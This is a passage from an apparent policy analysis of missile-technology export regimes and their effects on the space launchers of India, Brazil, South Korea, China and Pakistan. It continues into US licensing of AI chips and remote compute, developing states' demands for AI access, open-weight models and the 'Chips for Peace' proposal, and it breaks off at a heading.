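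These steps followed a political decision. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's profile *India’s Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, a joint statement by India and the United States in 2005 brought Indian export rules into line with the MTCR's. The statement also promised cooperation on civilian nuclear energy, and the United States wanted a strong India to balance China. India therefore took on the main duty of an MTCR member, controlling its own exports, eleven years before it joined.

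US policy suggests that the Code did not slow the growth of cooperation. The United States, the supplier that had done most to obstruct India's launchers, had subscribed to the Code in 2002. If the Code's call for "necessary vigilance" made any government more cautious in dealing with India, it should have made the United States more cautious, but the United States was relaxing its restrictions.

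### What India gained by joining

*India Signs Hague Code of Conduct* (Roychaudhury, 2016) reports that India first said it wanted to join the MTCR about three years before it applied in June 2015, and describes the Code as a step towards acceptance. Italy reportedly held up the application that October over an unrelated dispute about India's prosecution of two Italian marines for killing fishermen. India subscribed to the Code in June 2016 and entered the MTCR less than four weeks later.

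Foreign Ministry spokesman Vikas Swarup said that joining the Code showed India's "readiness to further strengthen the global non-proliferation regimes", The Hindu reported. According to Scroll.in, he also said that the Code would not affect national security "in any manner, whatsoever", and the ministry said that the Agni missile programme would continue. India was presenting itself as a responsible military power, whereas in 2002 it had spoken as a developing country with a civilian space programme.

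Subscribing to the Code may well have helped India join the MTCR. The group has admitted only two countries since the Code opened, Bulgaria in 2004 and India later, and both had already subscribed when they were admitted. China, which had not subscribed, tried to join and failed. But the MTCR does not formally require members to subscribe, and China's record of missile exports is enough to explain its failure.

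India's clearest technical gain from joining the MTCR was military. India and Russia jointly make the BrahMos cruise missile. They had kept its range just under 300 km because Russia applied the MTCR's limits to non-members. In October 2016, less than four months after India joined, they agreed to extend the range, and by March 2017 they had tested a version that could fly about 450 km. The Code did not contribute to this gain because it does not cover cruise missiles.

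A comparable gain for India's launchers is harder to find. MTCR membership gives a country no right to buy anything from other members, and American policy was stricter than the group's rules required. Van Diepen explains in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that US policy was not to support launchers at all in countries outside the MTCR. In member countries, the United States had since 1993 declined to "encourage" launcher programmes unless it had supported them before the MTCR began in 1987, and in practice it generally exported only to the European and Japanese programmes. Joining the MTCR brought India under the policy for members, but Washington still would not encourage its launchers.

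In 2018 the United States put India in its most favoured group for a licence exemption covering many sensitive goods, but the exemption excludes items controlled as missile technology. In January 2025, more than eight years after India had joined both the Code and the MTCR, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan told Indian officials in New Delhi that a coming change to American missile export policy would help commercial space cooperation.

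India's largest joint project with NASA also began before India subscribed to the Code. The two countries' space agencies agreed in 2014 to build NISAR, a radar satellite for observing the Earth. An Indian GSLV rocket with India's own hydrogen-fuelled upper stage launched it in July 2025.

### Brazil inside the MTCR and outside the Code

Brazil belongs to the MTCR but has never subscribed to the Code. Staying out does not seem to have kept it from finding partners among the states that had joined. Germany, a subscriber from the start, worked with Brazil on sounding rockets for years. Ukraine, another early subscriber, agreed in 2003 to launch its Cyclone-4 rocket from Brazil's Alcântara site, but Brazil abandoned the project in 2015 after long delays and rising costs.

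The United States tried to limit what Brazil could learn from Ukraine. In a 2009 cable later published by WikiLeaks, the State Department said it did not oppose a launch site at Alcântara as long as the project passed no rocket technology to Brazil. It cited its long-standing policy of not encouraging Brazil to develop its own launcher. This is the 1993 policy that Van Diepen describes, and it applied even when Brazil was a member of the MTCR.

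Lack of money was at least as great a problem. A Wilson Center comparison (2019) put the budget of Brazil's space agency at $70 million in 2015 and India's at $1.16 billion. By 2019 Brazil's had fallen to about $45 million. Easier access to foreign engines would not have produced a reliable launcher on that budget.

Brazil's most important change since then came from a deal with the United States. The two governments signed an agreement to protect American technology at Alcântara in March 2019, and it took effect that December, according to the International Trade Administration's *Brazil Country Commercial Guide*. The deal revived an agreement that Brazil's Congress had refused to approve after 2000. The Brazilian government's pamphlet for members of Congress, *Conhecendo o Acordo de Salvaguardas Tecnológicas*, argued that about 80% of the world's space equipment contained American components,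 so without an agreement Brazil would be shut out of most of the launch business. It estimated that Brazil had lost $3.9 billion in income over twenty years, generously assuming that the country would have won 5% of the world's launches.

Under the *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (Diário do Senado Federal, 2019), Brazil may spend its income from these launches on its space programme but not on rockets in the MTCR's Category I, including a satellite launcher of its own. The 2000 agreement had the same restriction. Brazil can still pay for a launcher from taxes, so the rule forbids little in principle, but launch fees could have made a real difference because its space budget is so small.

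Brazil must also keep out significant equipment, technology, labour or money from countries outside the MTCR unless both governments agree otherwise. China, Brazil's partner on several Earth-observation satellites, is outside the MTCR. American participants may not help Brazilians to design, build or repair American rockets or spacecraft unless the US government authorises it. According to the pamphlet, the agreement does not provide for any transfer of technology.

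Brazil thus gained the chance to host launches but no help building a launcher. It gained this without subscribing to the Code. Canada, which subscribed and is a founding member of the MTCR, has waited longer. Canada and the United States announced in August 2024 that they had finished the main negotiations on a similar agreement, but two years later SpaceQ, a Canadian news site, found no public record that they had signed it.

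Few customers have come to Alcântara. In 2021 Brazil chose four North American companies to operate there, according to the University of Navarra's *Brasil atrae operadores espaciales a su base de lanzamientos de Alcántara*, but the best known, Virgin Orbit, went bankrupt in 2023. The Wilson Center had warned that large American firms showed little interest because they could already launch from Florida.

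A South Korean company, Innospace, has been the most active customer. Its HANBIT-Nano rocket crashed shortly after lift-off in December 2025 with five small satellites among its cargo (The Rio Times' *Alcântara Rocket Explosion Tests Brazil’s Bid To Rebuild A Launch Industry*). On 29 November 2026, Innospace flew an improved version of Sebit, a smaller suborbital rocket (The Korea Herald's *Innospace successfully conducts test flight of suborbital rocket from Brazil* (2026)). It rose 28.6 km and travelled 90.7 km in 213 seconds, according to Agência Brasil's *Foguete sul-coreano é lançado com sucesso de Alcântara, no Maranhão* (2026).

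### South Korea's agreement with Washington

South Korea belonged to the NPT, joined the MTCR in 2001 and subscribed to the Code at its launch. It was still less free than India to build a space launcher, because of a bilateral arrangement with the United States, its main ally.

In 1979 South Korea agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km in return for American help with them. The two governments raised the limit to 300 km in 2001 and later to 800 km. The 2001 version let South Korea build liquid-fuelled space launchers of any size but kept its solid-fuelled ones very small. When the governments lifted that restriction in July 2020, Kim Hyun-chong, a South Korean security adviser, said that reaching low orbit with solid fuel took fifty to sixty times the total thrust the agreement had allowed.

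The rule treated the fuels differently because solid fuel suits missiles better. India and Brazil had complained about this kind of rule, which restricts a civilian rocket because it resembles a weapon. But South Korea had accepted the rule from an ally, and subscribing to the Code did not loosen it.

Subscribing also did not persuade other countries to share their rocket know-how. South Korea turned to Russia for its first launcher, the Naro. Russia supplied finished first stages but withheld the technology inside them, much as it had sold India finished engine stages in the 1990s. The Naro failed in 2009 and 2010 before it reached orbit in 2013. South Korea then developed all three stages of a larger liquid-fuelled rocket, the Nuri, which succeeded in June 2022.

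Presidents Biden and Moon ended the remaining bilateral limits in May 2021. In December 2023 a South Korean solid-fuelled rocket put a satellite into orbit for the first time. The timing suggests that the limits had delayed this type of launcher, although South Korean engineers might have needed some of that time to develop it anyway.

### China and Pakistan outside both groups

China belongs to neither the Code nor the MTCR, yet it carried out more space launches than any other country in 2018 and 2019, according to Bondaz and colleagues. This is weak evidence about whether joining the Code affects access to space, because China had been launching satellites since 1970 and no longer depended on foreign help.

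China's launch companies have lost foreign business because of American export controls that predate the Code. In the late 1990s, American investigators concluded that US satellite firms had given China useful rocket knowledge while helping it investigate launch failures. Congress then moved satellites to the list of controlled military goods, and since 1999 the United States has in effect kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. If roughly 80% of satellites contain such parts, as Brazil estimates, this rules out most of the world's customers.

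Pakistan is outside the Code and has no launcher of its own, but it has obtained launches from other countries. A Chinese rocket launched its first satellite, Badr-1, in 1990, and a Russian rocket launched its second in December 2001. China built and launched a communications satellite for Pakistan in 2011, then launched two Earth-observation satellites in 2018 and another communications satellite in May 2024. Pakistan's access to space has therefore grown since 2002, though it depends heavily on China's goodwill.

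Pakistan's reliance on China is partly a choice, since the two countries are close military partners. The Code also did not bar subscribing states from launching satellites for Pakistan. In November 2013, for example, a Russian Dnepr rocket carried a small satellite built by Pakistani students.

US restrictions and a small budget explain Pakistan's lack of a launcher better than its absence from the Code does. The United States put Pakistan's space agency, SUPARCO, on its Entity List after the nuclear tests of 1998, and in 2000 it imposed sanctions on the agency for receiving missile technology from China. SUPARCO had worked on missiles as well as satellites, so suspicion of it rested on more than the similarity between launchers and missiles.

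### American export policy since January 2025

President Biden signed a memorandum on 3 January 2025 that loosened the 1993 policy. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it took effect immediately, although the government did not release the full text. According to the White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), the United States will consider exports of Category I launcher equipment, software and technology case by case for "select and vetted partner space programs". Both government and commercial programmes can qualify. Van Diepen concludes that countries outside the MTCR apparently can too, if they have strong export controls.

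The policy still excludes "complete production facilities" with everything needed to build a Category I rocket independently. The word "complete" leaves some doubt about whether partial factories are excluded too, but Van Diepen reads the memorandum as keeping the MTCR's absolute ban on exporting production facilities.

Under the memorandum, the United States still refuses to support large military missiles in countries outside the MTCR, but this refusal does not apply to space launchers. In its own export policy, the United States now makes the distinction between missiles and launchers that India wanted in 2002, though only for partners it chooses.

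American diplomats had long argued that missiles and launchers were interchangeable, so other governments should oppose Iranian and North Korean satellite launches. Van Diepen objects to the change because he thinks this argument will persuade fewer people if Washington helps some countries outside the MTCR with launchers. Russia or China could claim the same discretion and help their friends under the label of space technology. The risk is real, but the argument already had exceptions, since the Security Council had never treated South Korea's satellite launches like North Korea's.

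Van Diepen also expects American exports to strengthen foreign competitors. Wilson, in his article for CSIS, instead fears that American firms will lose sales to foreign companies that advertise products free of US export controls. Who is right depends on whether the foreign programmes would go ahead without American parts. The experience of India and South Korea suggests that determined governments with enough money will build launchers anyway, while Brazil's suggests that some will not manage it.

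The Trump administration continued in the same direction. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, 2026), signed on 20 August, gives the State and Commerce departments 120 days, until 18 December, to update export controls so that firms can sell launch technology to "allies and partners". It does not name the allies, and it requires changes only "as appropriate". Wilson has reason to be cautious, because the State Department's last attempt, a 2024 draft, set limits that industry criticised as arbitrary.

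### The Code, the MTCR and bilateral restrictions

| State | Hague Code | MTCR | Main outside restriction on its launchers | First orbital launch on its own rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Since 2016 | Since 2016 | US sanctions and pressure on suppliers, mostly before 2011 | 1980 |
| Brazil | Outside | Since 1995 | US policy of not encouraging its launcher | None |
| South Korea | Since 2002 | Since 2001 | Missile agreement with the US, until 2021 | 2013, with a Russian first stage |
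| China | Outside | Outside | US ban on launching satellites with American parts | 1970 |
| Pakistan | Outside | Outside | US sanctions and export licensing | None |

The United States imposed all the restrictions in the table, and none depended on whether a country had subscribed to the Code. India gained partners while outside the Code, and South Korea remained restricted after it subscribed. Neither the 2025 fact sheet nor the 2026 policy mentions the Code, and the 2025 policy makes export controls the criterion for choosing partners.

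The MTCR's effect is harder to separate from that of bilateral policy. Washington used the MTCR's list when it imposed sanctions on ISRO in 1992, and South Korea's 2001 missile limit matched the MTCR's Category I threshold. But other members interpreted the guidelines less strictly, as Russia did when it sold South Korea an entire first stage. The United States also reversed much of its policy in 2025, although the guidelines had not changed. So the MTCR supplied the list and a presumption against exports, but the United States largely chose how strictly to apply them.

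The five cases show that a state can stay out of the Code and still buy launches, find partners and sign a technology agreement with the United States, as Brazil did, and that a state can subscribe and get no help with its launcher. They do not rule out that the Code had some effect, because governments rarely publish their reasons for refusing an export. For example, an official may have cited "necessary vigilance" when refusing to export a valve or a guidance unit, without that reason becoming public.

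It is also hard to separate the Code's effect on India from the MTCR's, because India joined both in the same month. Brazil could provide a better test. It has been in the MTCR for three decades and already has its agreement with Washington, so if suppliers became more willing to sell it launcher technology after it subscribed to the Code, the Code would be a more likely explanation.

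## Developing states' claims to AI under limits on computing power

The United States was tightening its rules on AI chips while it loosened those on launcher exports. In November 2026 it added Brazil, whose launcher it had long declined to encourage, to the countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. Many developing states complain that such measures against weapons also hold back peaceful uses, much as India and Brazil did about rules on rockets in 2002.

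The complaint applies most to the fifty or so countries and territories that need these licences. Most other developing countries are free to buy the chips but lack the money and electricity to run many of them.

### Which chips and services need a licence

The computing power used to train and run AI models comes mainly from chips designed by a few American companies, above all Nvidia, and made in Taiwan. The US claims legal authority over these chips wherever they are made, because making them requires American technology. The November rule kept that worldwide scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Washington can therefore withhold most of the world's best AI chips by itself, whereas in 1993 it had to persuade Russia not to share its rocket engine know-how with India.

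The US Commerce Department rates chips mainly by total processing performance. This score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from 2024, does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

Whether a buyer needs a licence depends mostly on the country. The rule covers countries the department lists as national security or missile technology concerns, and countries under a US arms embargo. The missile group in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* includes China, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. With Brazil now added, eight of the nine best-known states outside the Hague Code need a licence for AI chips. The ninth, Israel, is also in the missile group, but earlier versions of the chip rule exempted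 it.

Pakistan and Egypt, which are both outside the Code and in the missile group, face limits on AI chips partly because Washington distrusts their missiles. Staying out of the Code did not put countries in that group, since Jordan, which took over the Code's chairmanship in 2026, is also in it.

The department normally presumes that it will refuse a licence to export advanced chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception. Officials now consider chips that score below 21,000 case by case, provided their memory is not too fast. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, but its newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples, and exporters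 must show that the sales will not delay orders from American buyers.

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. The US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre, in any country, will use them to supply a large volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

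The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for social media users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries that need a licence to import the chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon could therefore install H200s in São Paulo without a licence, but the Brazilian government would need one to buy them for its own supercomputer. India was in a similar position in the early 1990s, when it could buy satellite launches but not launcher technology.

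| Where the buyer is based | Importing advanced chips | Renting more than about 760 H200s' worth of compute abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria | No licence under these rules | No licence |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Licence, unless the company is American | No licence |
| Egypt, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Licence | No licence |
| China | Licence; case by case for H200-class chips, otherwise presumed refusal | Licence, case by case |
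| Iran, North Korea, Syria | Licence, presumed refusal | Licence, case by case |

The table leaves out other restrictions. Iran, for example, is also under a general US trade embargo.

A country cannot easily avoid these rules by designing its own chips. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and their operators must presume that certain designs are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

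An earlier US plan would have restricted far more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have left 18 close allies largely free to buy chips and capped sales to most other countries, including India and Brazil. The stated aim, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, was to give access to destinations that accepted security conditions. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, the trained parameters that their developers keep secret. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The new rule also removed the control on model weights, so US export policy on AI now relies almost entirely on controlling hardware.

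### Shortage and denial

Computing power for AI is very unevenly spread. In 2025 researchers at Oxford University found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations could use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that year that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters in its data, and China about 15 per cent. Those shares are rough, because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total.

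Export controls explain little of Africa's shortage of computing power. Only nine of its 54 states, including Egypt, Libya and Sudan, are in the groups for which chip exports need a licence. The other 45 can import an H200 chip as freely as Portugal can, yet the continent has only about 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. The UN Development Programme has reported that about 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need.

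A server with eight H200s costs around $300,000. A cluster of 760 chips, the size at which the remote-access rule begins to apply, would cost nearly $30 million, not counting the building, network or power supply. That is about two-thirds of the 2019 budget of Brazil's space agency. The cluster would still be small compared with those of the leading AI companies, which train models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

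Electricity is another limit. Those 760 chips would need about a megawatt, which most countries could supply, but the largest data centres need hundreds of megawatts. Rwanda's power stations could produce less than 500 megawatts in 2024. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and a government that can't both connect villages and power a data centre may reasonably choose the villages.

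India shows what a developing country can do when it has money and needs no licence. Its government has arranged access to more than 38,000 AI chips for Indian companies and researchers, at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than one US dollar) an hour. The 2025 framework would have capped India's purchases, so withdrawing it removed an obstacle.

It is hard to tell how far Pakistan's access to computing power is limited by lack of money and how far by American export controls. Pakistan has repeatedly needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, and would struggle to pay for a large cluster even if Washington approved every chip. It must also apply for a licence for the chips. Older rules, listed in the Federal Register (2024), require exporters to get a licence for any controlled American goods that they know will go to certain nuclear or missile work in Pakistan. A Pakistani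 hospital that wanted AI chips would have to deal with suspicions about other Pakistani organisations.

A licence requirement can also do harm even if no licence is refused. Luiz Queiroz, a Brazilian journalist, points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) that Brazil does not face a general embargo, because Washington can approve each sale. But he thinks the rule could affect both the federal government's planned supercomputer and private data centres that Brazil is trying to attract through its Redata programme. Investors may prefer to build in a country that doesn't need US approval to buy the chips.

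There are early signs of this. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of it presumably involved Chinese customers, whom the rule was meant to stop, so the figure does not measure harm to the host countries. Still, Southeast Asia has a lot to lose. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a booming data-centre industry in the four Southeast Asian countries that now need licences.

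### What developing states ask for

The older complaint about export controls was general and did not focus on AI when it first came before the UN General Assembly. In December 2021 the Assembly passed a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. It urged states to share materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and not to keep restrictions incompatible with their obligations. By 2024 support had grown to 105 votes.

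Iran explained its support in the First Committee in November 2021. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *EoV on Draft Resolution on Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2021) calls the right of all countries to take part in exchanging technology for peaceful purposes a "globally accepted norm". Iran's delegate blamed export control groups run by "small groupings of countries" for widening the gap between developed and developing states. He said some of the security concerns behind their restrictions were exaggerated or even false.

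Iran's wording resembles the promises of peaceful cooperation in the NPT and in the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. But each of those promises is part of a treaty that also obliges states not to build the weapon. There is no treaty on AI, so there is no agreed duty that a state could fulfil to earn a right to chips. A state denied chips could call the decision unfair or unwise, but would find it hard to show that it was illegal.

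On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI, 78/311, without a vote. It called for international cooperation to help developing countries build up their abilities in AI, and more than 140 states sponsored it. The United States supported it too, and in March had led its own AI resolution, in which the Assembly also promised to narrow the gap between countries.

The Chinese resolution won such broad agreement because it required little of anyone. It covered only non-military AI and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats could read that phrase as criticism of US chip controls, but the text did not mention the controls, as American diplomats could point out.

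India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit in its series to be held in a developing country. More than 80 governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration referred to a voluntary charter on spreading the basic resources for AI more widely. The General Assembly had created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, which was to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Developing countries' lack of AI capacity was one of the Dialogue's main subjects.

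At a summit in Havana in 2023, China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" and other practices that hinder development. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI could make wars faster and harder to control. He also spoke of AI's benefits and wanted developing countries to have a fair share of the technology.

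African governments have concentrated more on what they need to build. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers skills, data and infrastructure, and a declaration from a summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, though nobody has yet said convincingly where the money would come from. Such a fund would address the continent's main problem more directly than a change in US export law would.

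These governments use similar language about closing the "AI divide" but want different things. Iran and China mainly want other states to remove restrictions. Most African states need money, training and power stations, and would gain little if the United States abolished all its licence requirements for chips. India asks for wider access to AI but now belongs to some of the export control groups that Iran criticised.

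Singapore belongs to the Group of 77 but is one of the world's richest countries, and it has not presented the new rule as an injustice to the developing world. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The government said that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore was in effect asking Washington to judge buyers individually, as Argentina had asked suppliers to do in 2002.

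### China's comparison with nuclear energy

China has made the fullest political argument against the controls. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness, controllable AI, mutual learning between civilisations and better global governance. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) presented his speech as helping to close the AI divide.

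A few days later, Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) took up a New York Times commentary's argument that the United States treats advanced AI like nuclear weapons, to be closely guarded, while China treats it more like nuclear energy. The editorial accepted the comparison as broadly right and blamed the American view for chip controls and tighter access to the leading models. It argued that nuclear energy is dangerous too, but that people manage the danger through international standards, cooperation and safety rules instead of giving up the technology. It favoured the same approach to AI and presented Chinese open models as "international public goods".

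The comparison with nuclear energy is useful, but it supports open release less well than the editorial suggests. Under the NPT, a country without nuclear weapons that builds a reactor must let international inspectors account for its nuclear material. Suppliers also seldom sell uranium enrichment equipment, because it can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. If AI were like nuclear energy, developing countries would have a good claim to its benefits, but they would have to accept inspections, and suppliers would hold back the most sensitive technology. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot inspect how people use it or take it back.

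China does not treat all its own AI as a public good either. In April 2026 it halted the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

The editorial also states that US restrictions "have failed to contain China's progress", but China's success is weak evidence about whether the controls harm Pakistan or Egypt. China has its own chip industry, many engineers and plenty of electricity. Controls that it can work around might still stop a smaller country altogether.

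### Why the United States restricts the chips

The US government mainly argues that the same chips serve civilian, military and dangerous purposes. The November rule lists better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation among the possible results of advanced AI. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also links the controls to growing concern about the use of AI to hack and to design biological weapons.

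In one respect this argument is stronger than the one about space launchers. Engineers can learn a good deal about a rocket's purpose from its fuel, its upper stages and the time it takes to prepare, but they cannot learn a chip's purpose by examining it. A data centre can train a weather model and a model for finding software flaws on the same machines, and an observer outside the building could not tell which it was training. Suppliers therefore have to judge the user, or limit how much compute the user gets.

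The exemption for recommender systems shows that the department considers some uses harmless. But the exemption depends on companies telling the truth, because chips used to recommend videos could do other work. A licence at least lets officials ask who the customer is and set conditions.

The other American argument for the controls is the risk of diversion. A chip sold honestly to a company in one country can end up in another, or be used remotely by a customer there. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That would be around a million chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its supporting equipment. The power figure is one firm's estimate and is hard to check, but even a tenth of it would be a serious failure of the controls.

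The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Members of Congress are also examining whether officials mishandled a diversion investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Such cases make it reasonable to look closely at sales in Southeast Asia, a region much of this hardware passes through.

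The reasons for including Brazil are much less clear. The rule classes all five countries as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion but, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), never explains why Brazil is one of them. The newsletter suggests the reason is probably a data centre being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. TikTok's main product is a recommender system, which the remote-access rule exempts. If Pecém is the reason, every Brazilian university and company now needs permission because of one foreign customer.

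The licensing of AI chips differs from the old dispute about missiles, in which suppliers hesitated to sell India rocket technology because of what India itself might build. Brazil needs a licence because a third country might obtain the chips, which Brazil can only partly prevent. Nobody has suggested that Brazil would use them for weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and other penalties, which presses their governments to enforce American rules.

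Besides security, the controls are meant to preserve America's technological lead, and US officials say so openly. The January rule on sales to China cites a need to maintain American "technological superiority" and aims to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, praised the November rule for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protecting America's lead in AI.

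A country may have good security reasons for a policy of staying ahead of a military rival, but such a policy gives other countries no way to qualify for equal treatment, however peaceful they are, and it supports part of the Chinese complaint about monopoly. The department's own account, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is more favourable to buyers and commits the United States to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commerce. That is a fair description of the policy for most developing countries, which need no licence, but for Brazil it holds mainly if American companies own the data centres.

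### What open-weight models change

An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a Global Times article (Chen and Gu, 2026), describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight model at the time of its release. A country that downloads it gets the results of an enormous amount of training without paying for it.

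Running it still takes hardware, but not very much. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips would barely hold the model, while two ordinary servers with 16 chips in total would leave memory for its computations. The servers would cost around $600,000 and draw about 20 kilowatts, which a ministry or a good university in many developing countries could manage. Smaller open models run on a single chip or even a laptop.

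Open models weaken the claim that countries without large data centres are shut out of AI. No foreign company or government can switch off a model that is already on a country's own machines, whereas a subscription to an American service can be cut off. American AI companies do not offer their main services in some countries, including Iran. Engineers can also adapt an open model to a local language with far less compute than training one from scratch would take.

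Prices have fallen quickly as well. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of getting answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. A farming advice service that would have been far too expensive for a poor country in 2022 could be cheap to run two years later.

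Cheaper models do not close the gap in compute, because rich countries can use the savings to run larger models or many more copies. Two servers might be enough for one ministry, but a country that wanted every school and clinic to use a model of this size would need far more chips, or would have to rent them from foreign companies. AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, increase demand because each task may take thousands of steps.

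A country does not learn to build the next model by downloading an existing one, just as it does not learn to build rockets by buying a satellite launch. Training a model like Kimi K3 takes thousands of chips and engineers who have done it before. Many countries may not want to train large models, but for those that do, chip controls remain a serious obstacle even if every existing model is free.

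The supply of open models could also shrink. A company can stop publishing new ones at any time, and several of the best come from China, whose companies the US controls are meant to slow down. If the controls succeed, Chinese developers may have fewer or weaker models to give away, which would affect even countries that need no licence themselves. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may respond to the November rule by training their models at home and running them abroad.

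Open models create a problem for the American position too. Chip controls can limit who trains the strongest models and who runs thousands of copies at once. But they can do very little to stop a small group from using a published model to help with a cyberattack, because the group could run it on a few chips, far below any threshold in the rules. The security case for controls is therefore strongest for large clusters and weakest for a university in Egypt or Pakistan that wants 16 chips to run a model anyone can download.

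## Offers of AI access in return for restraint

Some researchers want the countries that lead in AI to share its benefits with states that accept safety rules. The idea resembles the incentive clause that negotiators cut from the Hague Code. Under the most complete AI proposals, a state that refused could also lose access to advanced chips, a penalty that the Code never had. Governments have shown little interest so far. The White House, France and the UN Secretary-General each proposed an initiative for safer AI in autumn 2026, but none appears to have promised models or chips to states that agree.

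### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of states led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most others. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower promised to spread the civilian uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

Members would regulate the most capable AI systems at home and share the benefits with countries that would otherwise gain little. To stop nonmembers from undercutting them, they would rely mainly on withholding chips and large-scale cloud computing. The common rules would apply only to models that tests showed could contribute to large-scale harm. Governments would find the developers of such models by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

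The states that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, and poorer members could choose from a list. O'Keefe suggests subsidised use of the leading models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash, but gives no amounts.

An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Its experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services to monitor the others. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the most advanced AI hardware and software.

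That threat depends on controlling the supply of chips. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, calculates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value. If China made its own advanced chips, he says, the plan would be seriously weakened unless China joined. He leaves open whether China should be admitted. He also assumes that private companies will do most of the work on advanced AI. Governments would find it harder to regulate their own projects.

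### Certifying countries

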